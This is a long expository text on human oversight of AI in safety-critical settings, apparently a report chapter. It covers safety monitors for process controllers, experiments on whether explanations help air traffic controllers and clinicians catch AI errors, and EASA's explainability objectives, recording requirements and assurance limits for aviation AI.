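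Doing nothing is safe for a battery, but many processes have no action that is safe in every situation. Closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow but may cause a worse accident if the water cools a reactor. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. For such processes, the monitor may need to forecast the effects of several actions, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

Operators need to see when the monitor has acted, what it did and how to regain control. Otherwise, they may think the AI closed the valve and wait for the AI to reopen it. Zech and colleagues recommend manual overrides and clearly communicated safety limits for AI in buildings, where the facility manager is legally responsible for safety and comfort. The plant should also record every intervention. If the monitor stops the AI once a year, the AI may have met an unusual situation, but nightly stops mean that the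 tank's safety depends on the monitor and the AI needs repair.

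## Experiments on whether explanations help operators

An explanation of a valve movement can be completely faithful and still not help the operator who reads it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people doing the job, usually in a simulator, and compare those people with others who do the same job without explanations. They have run such experiments in air traffic control, hospital medicine and military supervision. The results seem to contradict each other, partly because the experiments measured different things.

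### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation could help an operator in at least four ways:

- Liking: the operator prefers the display, or would choose to use it.
- Trust: the operator is willing to rely on the AI. Researchers ask about this in questionnaires or count how often people accept the AI's advice.
- Understanding: the operator knows what the AI is doing and why. Many experiments only ask whether people feel that they understand.
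- Catching errors: the operator accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

Catching errors matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to test, because the researchers have to make the AI wrong on purpose. Without wrong advice, an experiment can make a harmful explanation look helpful. Suppose the water tank's AI proposes 100 valve openings, of which 90 are good and 10 are dangerous. These figures are invented:

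| Proposals the operator accepts | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good (90) | 81 | 90 |
| Dangerous (10) | 5 | 9 |
| All (100) | 86 | 99 |

Acceptance rises from 86% to 99%, and the operator would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. But the operator now accepts nine dangerous openings instead of five. The explanation has helped the operator tell good proposals from dangerous ones only if a − b has risen, where a is the share of good proposals accepted and b is the share of dangerous ones accepted. Here a − b has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

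### The displays that air traffic controllers like

ARTIMATION, a European research project, built displays for software that resolves conflicts between aircraft. The software uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with many possible sets of flight paths and scores each for the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of instructions an air traffic controller would have to give. It then combines and alters mostly the best sets, over and over. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, described a first trial of three displays with nine air traffic controllers:

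- The solution-only display shows the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map adds green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would conflict with another. It is built from the paths that the algorithm tried, unlike the heat maps of input scores in the previous section.
- The storyboard shows the solution step by step. It can add a less efficient alternative, and what would have to happen if nobody acted right away.

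*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger trial in Toulouse with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

Participants found the display with the least explanation significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and said they understood its solutions better than the storyboard's (p = 0.030). All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it, while three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

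The experts said they preferred the plain display mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants also worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard would distract them from the rest of the traffic. They thought both would be more useful in training. Some participants, most often students, said they doubted their own solution when the AI proposed a different one. Such doubt takes time, but it could be useful if the AI is right.

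Nearly all the average scores in the 2024 paper are multiples of one-ninth. Some, such as 4.11 and 3.56, could not come from 21 people answering on a whole-number scale, so the averages may describe only nine people. The preferences from the interviews do not depend on these averages.

In January, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, published a new analysis of what appear to be the same 21 people, since the two groups match in size, age, sex and background. They compared only the solution-only display and the heat map, and used electrodes on the scalp to estimate mental workload:

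workload index = theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha to fall, so a high index suggests more effort. The index was significantly lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), for experts and students alike. Most of the total variation in the index came from differences between people, and the display accounted for less than 2% of it.

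Cartocci and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to use the AI with the heat map (p = 0.048). The 2024 result was the opposite, although both papers used the same participants and combined the same two ratings: whether participants wanted to keep using the tool, and whether its interface appealed to them. Cartocci and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Because the results conflict, the questionnaires can't settle which display air traffic controllers like better. The interviews are more consistent, at least for the experts, who still favoured the plain display according to the new paper's summary.

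The workload result is more interesting, but less effort does not necessarily mean better decisions, because someone who stops checking the AI also puts in less effort. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how quickly or accurately participants solved the problems. In their questionnaire, the heat map did not significantly change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.620).

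### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

An operator who understands a proposal better may like it less. MAHALO, another European project, found signs of this when it compared two ways of making advice acceptable to air traffic controllers, either by explaining it or by matching it to how each controller already works.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom they could analyse 32. Each participant first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later they supervised an AI that proposed a new heading for one of two aircraft on converging paths. The proposal was based on the participant's own habits, the group's habits, or an optimisation that ignored both. It appeared on one of three displays. The first showed only a line for the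 new heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third added a text that included the AI's target separation between the aircraft. Every participant saw all nine combinations of proposal and display in two traffic scenarios.

Westin and colleagues expected participants to respond better to fuller displays. They found no significant main effect of transparency, and responses tended to be better with the sparser displays. One possible reason is that the advice was already easy to understand. In the Swedish simulation, when participants saw only the line, the middle half of the ratings for understanding personalised advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, so a better explanation could not have raised them much.

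Personalisation had clearer effects, but they differed between the two simulations. Participants in one Italian scenario agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice based on their own habits (p = 0.028), while those in one Swedish scenario agreed much more with the personalised advice (p < 0.001). The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and kept the aircraft roughly 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. The personal models were also weak. Individual participants had provided too little data to train them, so the researchers built them from each person's most consistent choices.

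To understand the mixed results, Westin and colleagues divided the participants by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. The legal minimum at cruising altitude is normally 5 nautical miles, so both 7 and 10.5 are safe, but an air traffic controller who usually leaves 7 may see 10.5 as a needless detour. The text states this difference, which isn't obvious from a line on the screen. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the typical participant whose habits were close to the advice left the planned separation unchanged, while the typical participant whose habits were further from it changed the separation by 2.57 nautical miles.

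This pattern is plausible, but the statistics behind it are fragile. The analysis compared two groups on seven measures, in four scenarios, with three displays:

7 × 4 × 3 = 84 comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant differences. The paper lists 11, one of them in the wrong direction. The researchers also divided the participants into groups after seeing how their habits clustered.

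Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim to support informed decisions, and that better understanding need not produce more agreement with the AI. This is a sensible aim for regulators too. If a fuller display makes people change the AI's advice more often, it may be working well, provided they change the advice that needs changing. MAHALO could not test whether they do, because the advice differed from people's preferences without being dangerous.

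In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), a group drawn from both projects, recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure and for moments when the AI and the person disagree. They also suggest giving advice before the operator settles on a solution. One guideline states that more transparency improves understanding, which is a stronger claim than MAHALO's results support. The same article reports the greatest benefits from advice that closely matched the person's habits and came with little explanation.

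That combination would suit a busy air traffic controller, but an AI that has learned a controller's habits may also have learned their mistakes, and advice that resembles the controller's own solution is easy to accept without checking.

### Trust built on performance

The third European project, TAPAS, studied two jobs that give staff very different amounts of time to act. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, reports three-day simulations of each job with Spanish operational staff.

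The first job was planning the next day's traffic so that no sector received more aircraft than it could handle. A learned system chose delays for individual flights, and a decision tree that imitated it supplied the explanations. Users found these appropriate but sometimes hard to reach. They had no use for a record of how the algorithm reached its answer at each step, though they thought it would probably help in training and certification. They wanted to see how a plan would affect each sector and, when necessary, trace that effect to individual flights.

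Even with hours available, planners cared more about whether the plan worked than about having it explained. European traffic planners already use a program called CASA to allocate delays. They can't see how it reaches its results, but they trust it because it solves the problem.

The second job was resolving conflicts in live traffic. A learned system proposed changes of course, altitude or speed, and a table listed the aircraft involved, the time left, the predicted closest distance and a ranking of solutions. The researchers left out explanations of the model because operators would have little time to read them. Participants agreed that the table was enough, and said they would probably hide much of it. Most wanted a single solution with the option to look for others. They often accepted proposals they would not have chosen themselves, as long as these solved the conflict.

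Valle and colleagues conclude that reliable solutions matter more to users than explanations, and that one bad failure can quickly destroy trust that took a long time to build. Their evidence comes from questionnaires, observation and discussions. They do not report how many people took part, and they had no comparison group working without the table. A later article on the live-traffic system, *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers*, reports that air traffic controllers validated the system's transparency in simulation.

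Zou and Borst note that all three projects, despite their different designs, put the proposed solution and its expected outcome at the centre of the display. None of the results above suggests that operators would do well without these two items, but there is disagreement over what to add to them.

Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has tried showing controllers which aircraft affect an AI agent's decisions. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings on two agents. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon plans the routes of several aircraft together to find the best overall result. Air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching the agents run a simulated sector. The display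 marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to the one it was directing, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

These marks helped participants find a weakness in Hawk. It treated a slow aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but one participant objected that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum separation. The participants could tell why Hawk was being too cautious. In another case, Hawk kept directing an aircraft that a competent air traffic controller would have sent back on its own route, and they could not work out the reason.

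Participants liked having Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to understand, and one called them "a lot to interpret". This is a problem for designers, because an agent that considers more aircraft at once has more to explain. Trust depended on whether the agents controlled traffic to a professional standard. Participants became more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, even when its behaviour was safe and they could see what it was doing.

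The Bluebird study is qualitative. It does not report the number of participants or any measurements of trust or performance, and it did not compare people with and without the display. The participants also had nothing to do but watch. The study is still useful evidence that a well-chosen display can let an expert diagnose an AI's poor judgement, which neither ARTIMATION nor MAHALO tested.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

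TAPAS did test what happens when the AI fails. In some runs, the AI malfunctioned while resolving conflicts by itself. The air traffic controller noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts by hand. Valle and colleagues had expected well-trained people to do this, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the display contributed. Participants feared that years of monitoring would erode the skills they had just used, a concern Bainbridge raised long ago.

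An AI that stops working is also easier to notice than one that gives a plausible but wrong answer. The best experiments on wrong answers come from medicine and are a few years old. AI systems have changed a lot since then, but the experiments mainly tested how people respond to advice, which probably changes more slowly.

In 2023, Myura Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients described on a screen. Each doctor worked through 16 cases under four conditions: with no advice, with the doses other doctors had chosen, with an AI's suggestion, or with the suggestion and a simple explanation. The AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than the other doctors were.

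That last result is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires in general. But an explanation could have helped doctors resist bad suggestions while leaving the average influence unchanged. The same research group looked at this more closely in 2024, with 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors chose a dose, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their minds. Eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked.

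Doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably longer at any of the explanations in the unsafe cases, and one would expect them to have done so if the explanations were helping them decide whether to reject the advice. Again, how useful doctors said the explanations were had no relation to how much they looked at them.

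Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the largest test of whether explanations protect people from a faulty model, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and showed them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant areas, so an attentive clinician could in principle have noticed the bias.

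| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations restored only about a fifth of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues report this improvement as 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could therefore be a slight further drop in accuracy or a recovery of more than half the loss. The experiment shows that heat maps don't fully protect clinicians, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

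This result may not apply to a control room. The clinicians read cases online, with no patient in front of them, and most had little practice in interpreting such heat maps. A plant operator sees the same process every day and soon observes the result of a bad action. On the other hand, the explanations were ineffective even though clinicians could take as long as they liked over each case, which most operators can't.

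### What plant operators need to see

Owners of nuclear power plants have a particular interest in this question because they want more automation to reduce operating costs. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) discuss how much plant staff should know about the inner workings of their automation. They distinguish two meanings of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency, the usual meaning in this subject, makes the automation's goals and activities visible. "Seeing-through" transparency, a common meaning in computer networking, makes the technology so unobtrusive that the user forgets it is there. Someone who asks for a "transparent" system could therefore get the opposite of what they wanted.

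Their example of the second kind is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between the software's developers and the regulator showing that Boeing intended it to stay in the background. The accidents had several causes, including reliance on a single sensor, but they show what can happen when pilots don't know that a system exists or what it can do. So the weak evidence for detailed explanations doesn't justify hiding what the automation does.

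The same report examines how well experiments support Chen and colleagues' three-level model, in which a display shows an agent's actions, its reasons and the predicted results. Most of these experiments used military tasks such as supervising robots. More transparency sometimes improved task performance, as the model predicted, but not consistently from level to level. Effects on workload were mostly weak. Trust increased convincingly in some experiments, but only in part of the data in others. One set of results on situation awareness matched several of the model's predictions, though the effects were small, and another experiment found no effect.

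The difficulty arises partly because researchers built the levels differently. In some displays, information that belongs to one level of the model appeared at another, even within the same laboratory. If one team's "reasons" display includes the predicted result and another's doesn't, comparing their levels provides little evidence about whether reasons help. Skraaning and colleagues judged it too early to treat the model as validated.

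Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reported more favourable results in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, their 2024 systematic review of 17 controlled experiments on transparency. People who supervised agents or responded to their proposals tended to have better situation awareness and perform better when the agents were more transparent, without a higher workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

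The review and the air traffic projects conflict less than they seem to. In the 17 experiments, transparency included plans, predicted results and current status as well as reasons. ARTIMATION's plainest display already included the plan and the predicted separation, as did much of what the TAPAS participants saw. An experiment that starts from such a display can measure only the benefit of adding more, while one that starts from a bare recommendation may find a large benefit from information that the air traffic displays already showed.

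### Which outcomes the evidence supports

Among the four outcomes, the evidence that explanations help is strongest for understanding. The review's results on situation awareness are positive overall, particularly when the information covers what the system is doing and what will happen next. The evidence for adding the model's reasons is much weaker, and MAHALO found no clear gain from its fuller displays. Whether operators like explanations depends on the person and the time available, and experienced air traffic controllers mostly prefer less explanation in live work. Trust seems to depend more on how well the system performs than on how good its explanations are, although the strongest statements of this come from discussions with small groups.

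For catching errors, there is little evidence that explanations of a model's output help, and the medical experiments give some reason to doubt it. That doesn't prove they are useless, because most experiments were too small to tell. Suppose operators catch half of an AI's wrong proposals without an explanation, and researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. If each operator sees one wrong proposal, the usual formula for 80% power and a 5% significance threshold gives the number needed for each display:

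n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

An experiment with two displays would need 182 operators, while the ARTIMATION and MAHALO analyses had 21 and 32. Showing each person more wrong proposals would reduce the number needed, but if the AI is wrong in five of 18 runs, participants soon learn to check everything, which they would not do with a system that had worked well for a year.

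An operating organisation could avoid this problem by adding a rare simulated fault to its operators' existing training and recording who notices it with each display. Until someone collects such data, a maker who tells a regulator that the AI's explanations will let operators catch its mistakes is relying on an effect that experiments have not established.

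## Aviation rules and two kinds of explainability

European aviation guidance calls for explanations despite this weak evidence, but the kind depends on who receives them. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which is for pilots and air traffic controllers, from development and post-operations explainability, which is for engineers, authorities and investigators. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply parts of it to an individual certification project.

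### One definition and four groups of people

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Whether an explanation meets most of these criteria depends on who receives it. A chart of a model's responses to 10,000 weather reports may be relevant and timely for an engineer who has a month to study it, but not for a pilot with a sick passenger on board.

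EASA names four groups of roles that need explanations:

- people who develop the AI, such as software engineers and data scientists
- people who approve or certify it
- people who work with it in operation, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers
- people who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators.

EASA then sorts these groups into two columns in a table of motives. Explanations should help people in operation trust the AI, anticipate its behaviour and understand its actions. The other three groups share a column because they all want a very detailed view of the AI's inner workings. They want to connect inputs with outputs, find the model's limits, detect bias and see where it performs badly, and they need material for certification, continuing oversight and accident investigation.

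Investigators and regulators share a column, although an investigator looks at one past event and a regulator has to consider many future flights. Trust is also an awkward motive to list in the operator's column, because EASA accepts that some explanations will not increase it.

### Why operators need explanations from Level 1B upwards

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. The table combines its descriptions with its examples.

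| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanations for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person does both, with better information from the AI | A cockpit display that helps pilots detect other aircraft | None beyond what existing display rules require |
| 1B | The AI recommends, and the person decides and acts | Choosing a diversion airport | Enough to judge the recommendation |
| 2A | The AI can act on its own within a fixed division of tasks, and the person can override it | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the AI decides and does, and explanations short enough to absorb |
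| 2B | The AI and the person share a goal and can divide the work differently as they go | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | The AI does both, and a person can override it when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The AI does both, with no person involved | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no operator |

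At Level 1A, operators do the same job as before with better information, so EASA sees no need for special explanations. At Level 1B, the AI gives them a recommendation, and they need a way to tell whether to follow it.

Existing certification rules require cockpit displays that crews can use and that help them recover from their own errors. EASA considers these rules a valid starting point for Level 1, but it found nothing comparable for air traffic control. European law requires a provider to assess the safety of a change to its equipment, including the effect on people, but does not require the equipment's design to take human factors into account.

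A Level 1A tool can still mislead its user. One of EASA's examples is software that predicts an aircraft's climb and checks it for conflicts. If the model overestimates the rate of climb, the air traffic controller may see no conflict where there is one. The controller also has no explanation to examine.

Protection against that error has to come from the other kind of explainability, which is for the regulator and which EASA expects to be necessary at all levels. How much the regulator needs depends mainly on how serious a failure would be, while how much the operator needs depends on how much the AI decides. The climb predictor might therefore need extensive evidence for the regulator and no explanation for the operator. A virtual assistant that plans cabin service with the crew might need extensive explanations for the operator and little evidence for the regulator.

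Level 1B is likely to matter most in the near future. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

### What the maker has to document about the model

EASA sets 19 objectives on the two kinds of explainability for the maker (the "applicant") to meet. The first nine concern development and the period after operation.

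Under EXP-01, the maker lists everyone, other than the operator, who needs explanations, along with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, it describes what explanations each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find remaining bias and support the claim that the AI has no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the maker documents its explanation methods, which may describe the whole model, for example by generating the images that most strongly activate part of a network, or a single output, as heat maps do. EASA calls these examples illustrative, which is wise because some heat maps have performed very poorly in tests.

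This arrangement lets the maker write the first draft of what the regulator needs to know, and a regulator with too few specialists may not notice what the draft leaves out.

EASA requires learning assurance first and does not treat explanations as a substitute for other evidence. Learning assurance is planned work to show that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises and is robust. EASA says explainability is "impractical" without the confidence this work provides. Even an accurate explanation of a badly trained model would not make the model fit to use.

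The next five objectives are more concrete:

- EXP-04: the AI gives a level of confidence with its output.
- EXP-05: the system checks that its inputs are inside the operational design domain.
- EXP-06: it checks that its outputs meet the specified performance.
- EXP-07: it checks that confidence is high enough.
- EXP-08: it records the results of these checks.

The input check covers the distribution of the readings as well as their range. Suppose 2% of the flights in the training data had headwinds above 100 knots, but this winter 20% do. Every reading may be within range, but the AI is working in unfamiliar conditions ten times as often as it did in training.

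These checks serve both audiences. Under EXP-18, operators learn procedures for handling the results, and under EXP-19 they get information about unsafe conditions in time to act. The maker can later use the same results to see whether the model is getting worse. After most changes, the maker has to meet the objectives for these checks again. For example, if the maker installs the AI in a different aircraft type for the same purpose, EASA expects the list of people and their needs to stay the same, but the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again.

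### Who uses the recorded data

EXP-09 requires the maker to provide a way of recording and retrieving the data needed to explain the AI's behaviour and its interactions with the operator. Recording should start automatically, no later than the AI does, and continue for as long as the AI is running. EASA distinguishes three uses:

- The operating organisation, such as an airline, monitors whether its staff use the system safely. Some large aeroplanes already need a flight data monitoring programme, which could include the AI's data.
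- The maker looks for departures from expected behaviour, such as inputs that have drifted away from the original design domain.
- The investigator reconstructs an accident or serious incident.

Data for the airline and the maker should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, as well as longer-term trends. Data for an investigator should also show when communication between the AI and the operator broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the operator did. Only the investigator needs a memory unit that can survive a crash, keep its data without power and be found in the wreckage. One recorder can serve the airline, the maker and the investigator. EASA often prefers recording by a device separate from the AI to recording by the AI itself.

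EASA asks for the sequence of inputs and outputs but does not mention the internal memory that a full replay may need. The three uses also give the regulator no regular view of its own, so the regulator depends largely on what the maker reports as part of keeping its approval.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' data to punish them or for commercial gain, and that any use should require their collective consent. An official safety investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. But an airline's monitoring data could show which captains most often reject the AI's advice, and a captain who fears being identified this way might accept advice they should reject.

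### What pilots and air traffic controllers should receive

The remaining objectives in EASA's paper concern the operator. Under EXP-10, the maker decides what explanation each relevant output needs. EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous.

EXP-12 requires explanations to be relevant, which EASA defines as letting the operator judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests including the AI's goal, the circumstances it took into account, its data sources and any trade-off between cost and risk. It also suggests including information about the AI's training and the weight it gave each factor, but the air traffic controllers in Zou and Borst's survey found this kind of engineering information less useful during live work.

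Under EXP-13, the level of detail in an explanation should suit the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the general level of trust in the system. An urgent situation calls for a short explanation. The advice on trust is weaker, because a crew that trusts the AI too much most needs a reason to check it. EASA reasons that operators who trust the AI may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may ask for more. Under EXP-14, operators should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system has a setting for it. Under EXP-16, they can ask for more, which is similar to the "Why?" button that air traffic controllers requested in interviews.

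The maker also has to decide when an explanation appears (EXP-15). For example, if the AI can lower the landing gear, the crew needs to know before it does, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Training can also provide some of the explanation before the flight. EASA calls this latent explainability, because crews who know how the AI works can supply part of the explanation themselves.

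Finally, EXP-17 requires the maker to ensure that each explanation is valid. Validity depends on faithfulness and is harder to show than clarity, relevance, detail or timing. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on those four properties, but none for validity.

### One recommendation, three sets of information

EASA's example of a diversion assistant is close to products now in development. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The system was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition. The company says the pilot makes the decision and the software should let the crew trace its reasoning.

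Suppose a passenger on an airliner over northern Germany has a suspected heart attack. Hanover is 12 minutes away and Hamburg is 22, but the assistant recommends Hamburg. The table applies EASA's objectives to this case, using invented details.

| | What the pilot sees | What the authority received before approval | What the recorder stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Hamburg first, Hanover second | Results from 20,000 simulated diversions, including the worst ones | The full ranking and when it appeared |
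| Reasons | Crosswind at Hanover is 33 knots and the limit is 30 | Tests of how wind, fuel and runway length change the ranking | Position, fuel, wind and what the crew entered about the passenger |
| Data | The Hanover weather report is 50 minutes old | How the maker selected and checked the training data | Every weather report, with its time of issue |
| Confidence | Medium | How often the advice was sound at each level of confidence | The confidence value |
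| Limits | A warning if conditions are outside the design domain | Where the domain ends, with the rates of missed and false warnings | The result of each check |
| Crew's role | A button for more detail | The training plan and results of simulator trials with crews | Requests for detail, the crew's choice and cockpit voices |

The pilot can check the reason with simple geometry. The crosswind is the part of the wind that blows across the runway:

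crosswind = wind speed × sin(angle between wind and runway)

At Hanover the wind is 35 knots at 70 degrees to the runway, so the crosswind is 35 × 0.94, or 33 knots. The report is old, so the crew asks for a new one. The wind has dropped to 25 knots, which brings the crosswind down to 23 knots, within the limit. Landing at Hanover saves ten minutes. The pilot finds the problem by seeing the crosswind limit and the age of the wind report, without knowing anything about the model.

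The explanation could also be false in a way that the pilot cannot detect. Suppose the maker trained the model on the airline's past diversions, and the airline preferred airports where it had its own mechanics. The assistant might recommend Hamburg because the airline has mechanics there, even though the display shows only the wind as the reason. The authority can check for this bias by asking the maker to rerun the simulated cases with the mechanics moved to Hanover and everything else unchanged. If the recommendation changes to Hanover, the explanation is invalid and the display fails EXP-17.

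Investigators, airlines and manufacturers can use the records to answer other questions. If the crew had flown to Hamburg and the passenger had died, an investigator could see from the records that the weather report was out of date and whether anyone had opened the details. The airline could find out how often its crews check the age of a report. The manufacturer could count how many recommendations relied on old weather reports and change the software to fetch a new one before recommending anything.

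### The limit on AI in the most critical functions

Even a complete explanation of a learned model would not make it acceptable in every part of an aircraft. Aviation software and equipment have a development assurance level based on the worst result of a failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. In Issue 2, EASA said that it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. It limited unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D or below. Air traffic systems have equivalent limits on their own scales.

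EASA gave two reasons: there was little experience with its guidance, and there was no accepted way of meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The arithmetic of testing points the same way. Guidance for large aeroplanes normally allows a major failure less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one less than once in 10 million. If the same figures applied to the AI alone, 95% confidence would require about three times as many hours without a failure:

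major: 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours

hazardous: 3 × 10,000,000 = 30 million hours

A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would complete the first test in a year and the second in a century.

The diversion assistant may stay under the limit because the crew can check and reject its advice. A learned model that lands the aircraft in thick fog would not stay under it, because an error close to the ground could be catastrophic. Issue 2 also rules out lowering the assurance level of components inside the AI, although makers of conventional systems can sometimes lower a component's level when an independent backup limits the damage.

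EASA still plans a limit of this kind. The agency told Halldale that the rules it proposed in November 2025 initially limit the criticality of AI systems. The proposed rules also forbid safety-related AI to keep learning in service. To update a model, the maker has to retrain it separately and introduce the new version through a documented change.

EASA's more recent guidance may relax the limit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June draft, an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. If EASA kept the limit at C, a system that now needs level B might become eligible. The argument for the reduction is that people also die when a helpful system is refused. However,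 the maker would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system had much of a service record, when less assurance work would also make an error easier to miss.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The second proposal will connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list rules for areas including airworthiness, air traffic controller licensing, drones and aerodromes.

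Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had still not responded to them by 10 September, according to Ryan. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by 10 September. The 19 objectives remain guidance until both steps are complete.

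EASA based the rulemaking on Issue 2 and has so far kept its division between operators and everyone else. In comments to Halldale on the first proposal, EASA said that operators should understand the system's limits and be able to intervene safely, while organisations should keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The emphasis for operators is now on limits and intervention, whereas Issue 2 listed trust first. This is an improvement, because experiments give little reason to expect explanations to produce well-placed trust.

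The European Cockpit Association wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that a "black box", whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, is unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA accepts in Issue 2 that it may not always be possible to open the black box completely, and allows makers to address the remaining risk in other ways. Taken literally, the association's rule would exclude most neural networks, including some that a simple independent monitor could keep safe. But the association is right that regulators should not accept less control over a system because it is labelled "AI".

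On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, including those with no operator present (EASA, 2026). EASA's September conference paper also describes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background without interacting directly with an operator or contributing to a decision.

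The wider range of techniques is the most important change for explainability. Issue 2 left reinforcement learning for later, so it did not cover a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. Its sample explanation methods were for image networks, and a heat map of pixels does not help explain a controller that reads a few sensors. Symbolic systems are easier to explain in one respect, because they can list the facts and rules behind a conclusion.

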